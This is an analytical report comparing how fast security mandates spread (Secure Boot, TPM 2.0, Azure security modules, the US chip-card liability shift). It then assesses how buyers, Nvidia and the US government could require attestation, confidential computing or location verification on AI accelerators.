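Microsoft can enforce the use of other security features right away. It says that Azure Boost, a controller in its servers, gives a server access to Azure only after verifying that the server has an approved security configuration. A server that fails this check can't be used in Azure, even if Microsoft has already paid for it. The Department of Defense had no comparable way to make its branches use the TPMs they had bought.

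Microsoft is trying to turn its module into an industry standard, as it did with Cerberus. It has released the module's firmware as open source, along with a S.A.F.E. audit report. In October 2026, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip company Marvell formed an OCP group to write an open specification for security modules inside servers. *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*, their announcement in Design & Reuse, says that most cloud and enterprise servers still rely on modules elsewhere on the network or on software alone. The companies planned to release a first draft around OCP's summit that month and version 1.0 later. They set no date by which other server makers would have to include a module.

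## Which kind of mandate worked fastest

EA's Secure Boot requirement for *Battlefield 6* produced the fastest change of these cases. The share of the game's PCs with Secure Boot on rose by 30 percentage points within a month, while Microsoft's TPM 2.0 rule took about five years to reach half of business PCs. But EA relied on a feature that Microsoft had required in new PCs since 2012, so the two results measure different things.

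The table compares eight cases. M marks a published date, survey result or company statement; E marks an estimate or a description without a figure; and U means no public figure seems to exist. "Most" means more than half. Times are counted from the day the mandate took effect, or from release for Windows 11.

| Mandate and issuer | Notice | Devices bound | Adoption at announcement | Time to most new shipments | Time to most of the installed base | Enabled and used |
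|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot on PCs, 2012 (Microsoft) | 13 months (M) | New PCs certified for Windows 8 (M) | Low (E) | Probably 1 to 2 years (E) | 3 to 4 years at the earliest (E) | On by default, checks run at startup (M) |
| TPM 2.0 on PCs, 2016 (Microsoft) | 15 weeks, or 3 years from the first plan (M) | New models and major updates (M) | Many new PCs, few cheap ones (E) | Within 5 years, possibly at once (E) | About 5 years for business PCs (M) | On by default (M), use unknown (U) |
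| TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on servers, 2021 (Microsoft) | Under 7 months (M) | New server platforms (M) | "Pervasive" but optional (E) | U | Not by 2022, when 2.35% had TPM 2.0 on (M) | On by default (M), use unknown (U) |
| Windows 11, 2021 (Microsoft) | 4 years until free Windows 10 support ended (M) | PCs already in use (M) | 52.55% of business PCs passed the TPM test (M) | Does not apply | Just under 4 years for business PCs (M) | TPM on and available to Windows (M) |
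| Secure Boot for *Battlefield 6*, 2025 (EA) | Under a month for the beta, 2 months for the launch (M) | PCs of people who want to play (M) | 62.5% on, group unclear (M) | Does not apply | Already most, then 92.5% within a month (M) | On, and used against cheats (M) |
| TPM 1.2 or higher, 2007 (Department of Defense) | None (M) | The department's new computers, over a million a year (E) | Nearly all business PCs (E) | Already reached for business PCs (E) | 2.5 years or less for its own fleet (E) | No duty to turn it on (M), use unknown (U) |
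| Security module in Azure servers, 2025 (Microsoft as buyer) | Under a year (M) | Microsoft's own new servers (M) | None (E) | About a year (M) | 1.5 to 4 years (E) | Installed from 2025, open to customers from 2026 (M) |
| Caliptra in suppliers' chips (Microsoft and Google) | U | U | None in 2022 (E) | U | U | Some use at Google (M), otherwise unknown (U) |

Makers had at least 15 weeks' notice of the 2016 rule, rather than the 12 counted earlier, because CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016) reported it on April 13.

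### What explains the differences

Software requirements can work within weeks if people who don't comply immediately lose something they want. Nobody could play *Battlefield 6* with Secure Boot off, and most players could turn it on in their firmware settings for free. Activision set a similar rule for *Call of Duty*, a rival series. Lara (2025) reported in *Call of Duty Black Ops 7 Will Require Secure Boot* on August 7, three days after EA's announcement, that Secure Boot and TPM 2.0 would be optional at first and compulsory when the new game came out. Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) confirmed both requirements that November. Activision doesn't seem to have published how many players turned the features on.

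Windows 11 also came from a popular software company, but its adoption took years because owners faced no real penalty for staying on Windows 10 until October 2025. According to Dochy, Windows 11's share of business PCs rose 9.5 percentage points between July and September 2025, which implies a share of about 50.6% in July. That was three months before the penalty took effect and almost four years after Windows 11's release. Many of the remaining PCs also needed new hardware.

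EA had a use for Secure Boot from the first day. EA_Leeuw reported that the share of matches free of cheating rose from 93.1% at the start of the beta to nearly 98% at the end. EA was improving its cheat detection at the same time, so it's unclear how much Secure Boot contributed.

A cloud company can move almost as quickly with servers it designs itself. Microsoft put its security module in all new Azure servers within about a year of announcing it. The module takes longer to spread through the whole fleet, reaching half of Azure's servers in 18 months to four years at the retirement and growth rates assumed earlier.

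This is only one case, and Microsoft was its own supplier. Caliptra, which depends on other chip makers, still has no public adoption count. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that cloud buyers are fast when they control the design.

Certification reaches nearly every PC maker, and firmware TPMs made compliance cheap enough that the commercial penalty was sufficient to enforce it. But the installed base changed only as owners replaced their PCs, and three-quarters of business PCs took seven years to meet the TPM 2.0 test. Lansweeper (2023) projected that at the recent rate of about ten percentage points a year, all the devices could be ready for Windows 11 by 2026, a decade after the TPM rule. That was probably optimistic, since yearly gains tend to shrink as fewer old machines remain. Households may also be slower than the businesses in Lansweeper's sample. "Most of a decade"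 is therefore a fair description of the time needed to reach nearly all PCs, though reaching half of them took much less.

The Department of Defense probably had TPMs in most of its computers sooner than Microsoft had TPM 2.0 in most computers worldwide. The department's mandate still ranks last because its penalty was mild and nearly all the computers the department was buying would have had a TPM anyway.

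The best choice therefore depends on whether people's machines already have the hardware. If they do, a software requirement is fastest. If they don't, a buyer that designs its own servers can add the hardware to them within about a year. Of these mandates, only certification put new hardware into most of a market that the issuer didn't own.

### What could distort the ranking

Companies and governments often require a feature once its adoption is rising, because by then the feature is cheap and suppliers have less reason to object. The TPM 2.0 rule shows how much this timing can matter. By the earlier estimate, 89% of new business PCs had a working TPM 2.0 under the rule.

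If the share among new PCs had stayed at 60% without the rule, reaching 52.55% of the installed base would have taken 11.6 years, so the rule would have saved more than six years. If the share had instead started at 60% and risen by ten points a year until it also reached 89%, the wait would have been about 5.7 years, and the rule would have saved only about nine months.

Both baselines are invented, and no public data seem to show which is closer to reality, though CIO's 2016 description of the market supports the smaller saving. Forecasts can't replace the missing data, because the IDC forecast that eWeek cited was probably more than double the real number.

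This problem weakens the case for the TPM rule and the 2021 server rule, and it is the main reason the Pentagon's rule ranks last. It hardly affects *Battlefield 6*, because ordinary PC sales can't raise a share by 30 points in a month. It also has little effect on the Azure module, since no one else was going to put it in Microsoft's servers, or on Secure Boot in 2012, because PC makers needed Microsoft to coordinate the signing keys.

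When mandates overlap, the last one also tends to get the credit for adoption. Measured from Microsoft's certification rule in October 2012, Secure Boot took nearly 13 years to reach 92.5% of the PCs running *Call of Duty*. Lara also said the game was joining many other multiplayer games that were pushing for Secure Boot, so some players may have turned it on for another game. The Army's TPM requirement, which Nextgov reported, came before the department-wide rule.

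Allowing for overlap narrows the gap between software and certification. They worked as two stages of one process, and certification did the slow part.

Failed mandates are the hardest problem to correct for because they leave fewer records. Microsoft's first general TPM 2.0 rule is an exception, because Microsoft recorded its removal in a list. The same list shows that Microsoft had earlier dropped rules on battery life and case temperature, so withdrawals were evidently a normal part of the program. Measured from the abandoned plan of July 2013, TPM 2.0 took more than eight years to reach half of business PCs.

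Other issuers don't publish such lists. If Google asked a supplier for a security feature and gave up when the supplier refused, the public would probably never hear about it. A game company could likewise test a requirement and quietly drop it. The ranking therefore probably overrates cloud buyers and, to a lesser extent, software companies. Certification may look slower partly because its failures are public.

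### The 2015 shift in card fraud liability

US payment cards are a test case outside computing, with better yearly data. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard resemble platform owners because banks' cards and merchants' terminals have to work with the networks' systems.

A magnetic stripe gives the terminal the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip creates a unique code for each transaction. The chip standard, EMV, is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. It protects a purchase only if the card has a chip and the terminal reads it, so banks and merchants each had reason to wait for the other.

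The networks broke this deadlock by changing who paid for fraud. They announced the change in 2011 and 2012, to take effect on October 1, 2015 (Hayashi, 2025, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*). Until then, the bank that issued the card was liable for fraud in stores. Afterward, the merchant was liable if the card had a chip but the merchant had no terminal to read it. The bank stayed liable if both sides had upgraded or neither had.

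Suppose a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the counterfeit to buy a $500 television. The store would now lose the $500 if it could read only stripes, but not if it had a chip reader.

This mandate was looser than Microsoft's. Verreault (2021), a Visa vice president, wrote that a later date for fuel pumps was "not a deadline" and that merchants could decide whether to upgrade. The penalty also varied by merchant, since a jewelry store that attracted counterfeiters had much more to lose than a sandwich shop.

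### How quickly stores adopted chip readers

Visa published regular counts of merchant locations that accepted chip cards, including updates in September 2016, March 2017, December 2017, December 2018 and June 2019. It counted only locations that had completed a chip transaction in the previous 30 days, so the figures measure use and exclude stores that had bought a reader but not switched it on.

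EMVCo, the standards body owned by the card networks, tracked the share of in-person transactions in which a terminal read a chip. Its figures appear in Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*, Digital Transactions' *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Count Surpasses 1 Billion* (2020) and a report by Payments Dive. The 2022 figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Detailed Data, NPIPS (CY 2021 and 2022)* (2024).

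| Date | Locations accepting chips | Share of US storefronts | Chip share of in-person transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | About 8.5% (estimate) | – |
| December 2015 | 766,000 | – | 1.98% |
| December 2016 | 1.81 million | – | 18.61% |
| December 2017 | 2.7 million | 59% | 41.2% |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% | 53.5% |
| 2019 (June for locations) | 3.7 million | 80% | 63% |
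| Late 2021 | – | – | 81.7% |
| 2022 | – | – | 87.5% |

Despite four years of notice, fewer than a tenth of storefronts were accepting chips just before the shift. Another 628,000 locations began accepting them in the next six months, and the share of storefronts that did so passed half during 2017, about two years after the shift. The share of transactions made with chips passed half in 2018. Visa alone processed 79 million chip transactions in September 2015 and 2.05 billion in June 2019.

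Large merchants moved first. Digital Transactions reported that 96% of the top 200 US merchants took chip cards when Visa put the share of all storefronts at 55%. This may explain why chips spread faster by value than by number. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that the chip share of in-person spending rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. It passed half in 2017, according to PaymentsJournal's *How Did Chip Authenticated Payments Fair in 2017*.

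The process of getting terminals approved seems to have held some merchants back. In June 2016, Visa streamlined its certification process and temporarily eased the penalties for merchants that weren't ready (Visa, 2016). Some of the growth that followed may therefore have come from faster approvals rather than fear of fraud losses.

The banks' side of the change looks much less complete when measured by cards than by payments. EMVCo's *Worldwide EMV Chip Card Deployment and Adoption* (2020) put the number of US chip cards at 785 million in 2017 and 1.074 billion in 2019, but their share of all cards rose only from 58.5% to 60.9%. By late 2021, only 62.8% of cards had chips, even though 81.7% of in-person transactions used chips. Many of the cards without chips were probably prepaid or rarely used.

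The switch to chip cards mostly fits the pattern in computing. Merchants could replace a terminal before it wore out, so chip readers reached most storefronts in about two years, compared with five for TPM 2.0 in business PCs. But merchants had to buy equipment and get it working, so the change took far longer than turning on Secure Boot for a game.

Again, there is no baseline for how quickly US merchants would have adopted chips without the liability shift. By 2018, chips were used for more than 90% of in-person transactions in every region EMVCo tracked outside the US except Asia, where the share was 68.2%, according to Digital Transactions. US merchants would probably have adopted chips eventually anyway, but the low US share in 2015 suggests they were in no hurry.

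### Fuel pumps

Visa gave gas stations until October 2017 to add chip readers to their pumps, two years longer than it gave stores. It then moved the deadline to October 2020, and later to April 17, 2021. Visa, quoted by Krebs on Security, said it postponed the first deadline because approved equipment was in short supply and some older pumps had to be replaced before they could take chip readers, which meant hiring specialists and breaking into concrete.

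Fortune (2020) put the industry's total cost at more than $3.9 billion. Joshua Smith, whose company sells payment systems to gas stations, told Fortune that there weren't enough technicians or pumps to do the work on time. The pandemic caused the last delay.

Many gas stations also run a store, so the same business has card readers both indoors and at the pumps. In a 2019 survey reported by NACS (2020), a trade association for convenience stores, 86% of sites had chip readers fully working indoors but only 14% had them fully working at the pumps. The pumps cost more to upgrade, and liability for fraud at the pumps had not yet shifted. A business's general attitude to security can't explain the gap, because it would affect both kinds of reader.

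The approaching penalty didn't persuade all gas stations to install chip readers. American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it* explained that replacing pumps could cost a station more than the fraud losses it expected. In a fall 2020 survey, 31% of station operators had no chip readers at their pumps, and 18% of those operators were undecided about ever installing them.

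In December 2021, eight months after the date for fuel pumps, 75% of Mastercard's pump transactions used a chip, according to FinTech Futures (2022). In stores, only 18.61% of transactions used a chip at the end of 2016, 15 months after their date. Pumps had an advantage because most drivers already carried chip cards by 2021, and pump owners had over five more years to prepare than stores did.

NACS's *25% of C-Stores Are Not EMV Compliant* (2022) reported that about a quarter of retailers had not upgraded a year after the shift. A company that sells pump payment terminals sponsored the article, and the figure may simply be Mastercard's 75% subtracted from 100%.

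### What happened to counterfeit fraud

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud losses at merchants that had fully upgraded to chip readers were 87% lower in the first quarter of 2019 than in the third quarter of 2015. Across all US merchants, they were 62% lower. The 62% figure better measures the overall effect, because criminals may have moved from stores with chip readers to stores without them.

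Some fraud also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by about $400 million. Growth in online shopping doesn't fully explain the rise in remote fraud, because fraud also rose as a share of remote spending.

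The later results for debit cards are worse. Hayashi measured fraud in basis points, each equal to $1 of fraud for every $10,000 spent. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud on debit cards fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. On networks that grew out of ATM systems and usually ask for a PIN, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then fell to 1.7.

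These results don't necessarily contradict Visa's. Visa counted dollars lost on its own credit and debit cards up to early 2019, while Hayashi calculated rates for debit cards on several networks up to 2021. Hayashi also had to estimate how much of the spending took place in person, so the rates are approximate.

The liability shift moved more of the cost of fraud to merchants, as intended. By 2021, they were losing 7.9 basis points to in-person debit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with 4.3 for the banks. But the rate of counterfeit fraud on those cards was no lower than in 2015.

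Hayashi suggests that card skimming may explain part of the later rise. Criminals hide devices in card readers to copy the stripe, and can then put the data on a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe, so even a store with a chip reader can accept the counterfeit.

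## Levers over AI chips held by buyers and chip makers

No company seems to have publicly set a security mandate for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, but several could. Hyperscalers buy enough accelerators to attach conditions to their orders, as Azure did with its device reviews. Nvidia supplies most of the accelerators that its customers don't design themselves, so it could set requirements as Microsoft does for PCs. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so they would have to pressure their cloud providers.

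All of these companies want chips that protect their own models and data, but they have much less reason to want chips that report on them or limit what they can do.

### How concentrated the buyers are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 GPUs based on its peak speed, so the figures measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

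Nvidia's sales are less concentrated than that. The table uses the quarterly figures in Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform*.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data center revenue | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | 48% |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 68% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 57% |
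| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 55% |

Hyperscalers spent 15% more in the July 2026 quarter than in the January quarter, but spending doubled among all other buyers, which include smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses.

If the hyperscalers together refused to buy GPUs without a given security feature, their requirement would directly cover about 55% of Nvidia's data center sales. It would probably reach many of the other sales, because Nvidia would have little reason to design a second version without the feature. The Pentagon's share of the PC market was far too small for its purchasing rules to have this effect.

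A single hyperscaler has much less influence. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, or an average of 10% to 12.5% each. Nvidia doesn't name them in its accounts. In the July 2026 quarter, one direct customer provided 16% of total revenue, but Nvidia counts server makers and distributors as direct customers, so this one may be a server maker building machines for several clouds.

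### Large orders as a chance to set terms

A buyer's best chance to ask for a feature is before it signs a large order, while the supplier still wants the sale. AMD has announced several such orders. In July 2026, AMD (2026) said that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI455X accelerators and OpenAI expected to start using them in the fourth quarter. Meta was testing the same system, Helios, which puts 72 of the accelerators in one rack. Anthropic's order alone could draw slightly more power than OpenAI's whole computing fleet did at the end of 2025.

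As the smaller supplier, AMD has good reason to accommodate these customers. But Helios was already in production before the announcement, so new terms for those deliveries could change the firmware and settings but not the chip. Customers would have to request new hardware for a later model. AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028, and the MI500 design is probably close to final. Meta may be in the best position to make such a request because it is designing large deployments jointly with AMD.

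AMD's announcement doesn't mention any security terms. Microsoft also plans to offer Helios in Azure, and its announcement doesn't give the order's size or mention any security conditions. The contracts are private and may contain such conditions.

Suppliers can set terms too, as Nvidia's recent deals show. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for a data center campus in Ohio that an OpenAI affiliate will rent. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. A buyer's main leverage is the threat to choose another chip maker, and OpenAI gave up most of that leverage at this site.

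The first of the campus's nine phases should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. That is at least 17 months after the agreement, longer than the 13 months PC makers had to prepare for Secure Boot. A buyer could use that time to get a feature into the hardware, but Nvidia's summary of the guarantees doesn't mention security requirements.

Amazon has made a similarly long commitment. Nvidia (2026) said on an August 2026 earnings call that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Some of those GPUs won't be built for more than a year, so there may still be time to add requirements for the later deliveries.

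### Why a threat to refuse is weak

Refusing a shipment of accelerators can hurt the buyer more than the supplier. Nvidia said on the same call that the cloud industry had a backlog of over $2 trillion in services ordered but not yet delivered. It expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investments in 2026. A cloud company that turned away GPUs over a missing security feature would have to keep some of its customers waiting.

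Nvidia would be under less pressure. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had $107.6 billion in data center revenue and a gross margin of 74.8%. A margin that high suggests that customers have few good alternatives.

If a hyperscaler that accounts for 12% of those data center sales stopped ordering for a quarter, Nvidia would need other buyers for about $13 billion of hardware. If chips were scarce, other customers would probably buy most of it, and the hyperscaler would lose its place in line.

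This could change if demand weakened. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia would find it hard to cut commitments that large quickly in a downturn, and might then agree to terms that it could ignore in 2026.

Hyperscalers can also ask for features that suppliers are willing to provide. In 2023, Microsoft joined AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia in writing shared requirements for managing GPUs and updating their firmware, along with a tool for acceptance tests. Until then, each cloud company had built its own procedures for each new chip. The shared requirements saved work for buyers and suppliers, and the suppliers had helped write them, so buyers didn't need to threaten to cancel orders.

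### Accelerators that hyperscalers design themselves

A hyperscaler that designs its own accelerator can add a feature without bargaining with Nvidia. Google has gone furthest in designing its own. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share comes from its own TPU chips. Google alone could therefore decide the security features of roughly 19% of the world's AI computing power. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

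Microsoft put its security module into all new Azure servers within about a year of announcing it, which suggests how quickly a company can act when it is its own customer. Adding a new root of trust to an accelerator such as a TPU would probably take longer, because it would have to be built into the next chip design. Firmware changes could be much faster.

These decisions may soon affect other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Those TPUs would include any protection that Google builds into them for its own use. Google would also become a platform owner, with some of the power over Anthropic's machines that Nvidia has over its customers' machines.

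### What Nvidia controls

Nvidia's power over its customers continues after the sale. Its data center GPUs start only with firmware Nvidia has signed, and programs can use them only through Nvidia's driver. Nvidia tests and certifies servers that other companies build around its GPUs, much as Microsoft certifies PCs. Since 2026, it has also offered monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence.

The table shows what Nvidia could require through each of these. Nvidia doesn't seem to have announced plans to use any of them this way.

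| Control | What Nvidia could require | Reaches GPUs already installed? | How an owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A version that adds a security check | Yes, if the hardware can support it | Keep the old firmware |
| Driver | Up-to-date firmware or a passed integrity check | Yes | Keep the old driver and go without updates |
| Server certification | Security features in new server models | No | Buy uncertified servers |
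| Fleet Intelligence | Regular integrity reports in return for technical support | Yes, on supported models | Go without support |

The driver is probably the strongest of these controls. A new version could block any GPU that fails a check, just as *Battlefield 6* won't start on a PC with Secure Boot off. Owners could keep the old driver, as many people kept Windows 10, but they would eventually miss security fixes and support for new AI software. That loss would hurt companies that compete on the speed of their models sooner than it hurt most PC owners.

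Nvidia has restricted its customers in this way before. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying graphics cards that gamers wanted, so in early 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card whose driver and firmware roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit. So Nvidia can impose a usage limit through software, but a single faulty release can undo it.

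Nvidia also has a commercial reason to avoid such restrictions. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over claims that its chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Customers based in China, including Hong Kong, provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter. Buyers in other countries might also hesitate to depend on chips that an American company could switch off.

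### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software helps data center operators find GPUs that are overheating, failing or idle. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The software became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

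A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the agent can only read data and can't change the server's settings. The agent's code is open source, so customers can check what it collects.

The software also performs attestation, daily or on request. Each GPU signs its measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service compares them with the known-good values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. The customer then sees whether each GPU passed.

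Nvidia avoids the shortage of known-good values that held back attestation with TPMs, because it makes the firmware, stores the values and runs the comparison. The drawback is that customers have to trust Nvidia at every step.

Fleet Intelligence can attest the integrity of only Nvidia's two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't attest it. If Nvidia made attestation compulsory today, many GPUs already in data centers couldn't meet the requirement.

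Nvidia has said less about whether the software could catch smugglers. It told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" of its restricted products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

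In its current form, the software would probably do little to stop a determined smuggler, who could choose not to install it. The attestation Nvidia describes covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, but not its location.

Compulsory location checks may still be feasible. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who once designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could carry out the checks in the proposed Chip Security Act. Nvidia's trade association had publicly called those requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Foster also supports the bill, so his account is fairly weak evidence of what Nvidia believes.

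### What AI companies want from hardware

AI companies have the most to lose if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to develop it. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their weights on other companies' machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that both own very little of the hardware they use and rent from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

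In a May 2024 post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called for GPUs that can prove their identity and integrity, and for model weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so a company could encrypt a model for a particular group of chips and a stolen copy would be useless on other chips.

Anthropic explored a similar idea in 2025, when it published research with the security company Pattern Labs on confidential inference, in which a model and its users' data stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine. Neither publication contained a deadline or a threat to withhold orders. Both were more like the cloud companies' shared specifications than Microsoft's certification rules.

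As large tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic could make these features a condition of their contracts, but it isn't publicly known whether either has. Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. In a separate estimate, it put OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI computing power at 10% to 15%. Scaling by capacity, Anthropic's share would be about 7% to 10%, and the two companies together would account for roughly a fifth of the total.

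A tenant can refuse to rent machines that lack a feature, but the cloud company has to get that feature from the chip maker, so both companies have to agree. Tenants may also accept weaker terms when they are short of chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and a company growing that fast can't easily reject many of the chips available.

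AI developers' influence could grow as they buy more hardware themselves. If Anthropic owned its TPUs, for example, it could negotiate security features directly with the supplier. But it would also need those features less, because it could control who had access to the machines.

### Who benefits from each feature

The comparison with PCs is weaker when a feature mainly benefits someone other than the buyer. Secure Boot sometimes inconvenienced owners, but it protected their machines. Some proposed features for AI accelerators would instead help a government or chip maker check on the owner.

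| Feature | What it does | Who benefits most | Would a buyer ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Proves a chip's identity and what firmware it is running | Whoever checks the result, often the owner or a tenant | Yes |
| Confidential computing | Keeps models and data hidden from whoever runs the machine | Tenants, and clouds that want their business | Yes, unless it slows the chip much |
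| Location verification | Checks that a chip is where its owner says it is | Governments that restrict chip exports | Rarely |
| Usage limits | Stop a chip from running, or from doing certain work, without permission | Governments and chip makers | Almost never |

Attestation can help different parties, depending on who receives the signed results. A cloud company can use them to find tampered GPUs, and a tenant can use them to check the machines it rents. A regulator could use the same results to check whether the owner has removed a restriction.

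Confidential computing helps tenants more directly than owners, because it protects a tenant's model from the cloud company's staff. Cloud companies still have a reason to pay for it if customers such as OpenAI would otherwise go elsewhere. This makes confidential computing, along with attestation, the most likely of these features to spread through purchasing alone.

Location verification is harder to sell to buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it as a proposed way to counter smuggling, which US export officials have too few resources to track themselves. An honest hyperscaler already knows where its chips are. It might find location checks useful for recovering stolen equipment, or accept them if the government eased export rules in return, but neither reason is likely to make it delay an order to get them.

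Usage limits add a new way for the buyer's hardware to fail. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. A faulty check could shut down GPUs that a legitimate owner was using. Hyperscalers would have to accept this risk on machines worth billions of dollars, so they are more likely to oppose the feature than to demand it.

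### Whether one root of trust can serve both purposes

The best counterargument is that these features can share most of the same hardware. A root of trust that lets a tenant check a GPU's firmware already has a protected key and a way to sign statements, and a location check can use both. A server at a known site sends the GPU a random number, the GPU signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server.

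The same hardware can support usage limits, since firmware that checks signatures at startup could also check for a signed license. Buyers who demand protection for their models would then pay for much of the hardware that a government might later want to use, including Caliptra or a similar design. The extra cost per chip could be small, as it was with Microsoft's TPM rule, which firmware TPMs made cheap to follow.

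This is a good argument about getting the hardware into chips, but a weaker one about getting anyone to use it for location checks. Someone would still have to run the servers, decide what counts as a failure and penalize owners whose chips didn't reply. A data center operator that controls its own network could block the requests if it faced no penalty for doing so. Even the Pentagon, which had no reason to resist, was slow to use the TPMs it bought.

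Sharing the hardware could also make buyers suspicious of it, as they were of the Clipper chip. If buyers expected a root of trust to later enforce limits on them, some might stop asking for one, or insist on a design whose keys and firmware they controlled.

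## Levers over AI chips held by governments

Governments can demand location checks even though buyers have little reason to ask for them. The US government has the most influence, because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad. It could refuse to buy chips without this feature, make it a condition of export, or require it by law. Its buying power is weak. Export rules can take effect within days but are easy to reverse. The main bill in Congress would allow years to meet its most demanding requirement.

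Smuggling is the main reason for the interest in government levers over AI chips. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the cases investigators uncovered. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* relies on indictments and press reports, including a case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

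### Government purchasing

No official figure for the US government's share of accelerator demand seems to be public, but a rough calculation suggests it is small. At the pace of the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia would sell about $430 billion of data center products a year. The House version of the 2027 defense bill authorizes roughly $1.15 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). If the government spent 1% of that on Nvidia's accelerators, it would account for about 2.7% of those sales. The 1% is a guess and probably too high, since the total also covers salaries, ships and fuel.

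General security rules already cover some of the AI hardware the government buys. The Defense Department's TPM rule applies to servers, including those with accelerators. NSA's encryption requirements will apply to new products for national security systems from January 2027. Neither rule requires location verification for accelerators.

The House defense bill would also stop the Pentagon from buying non-commercial silicon carbide chips made in China. Manufacturers use silicon carbide mainly in power electronics, so this rule wouldn't make AI accelerators more secure.

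Agencies also rent computing from cloud companies, which generally need approval under a federal program called FedRAMP. The government could add accelerator security to the conditions for approval. That might reach more machines than its direct purchases, but large cloud companies run some government services on separate hardware and could install compliant accelerators only there.

### Export licenses

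An export condition binds a US chip maker whatever the foreign buyer wants, because the company can't legally make the sale without a license.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an early 2025 authorization for foreign data centers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Applicants had to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country. BIS named delay-based location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to reply to a distant server, as one possible method.

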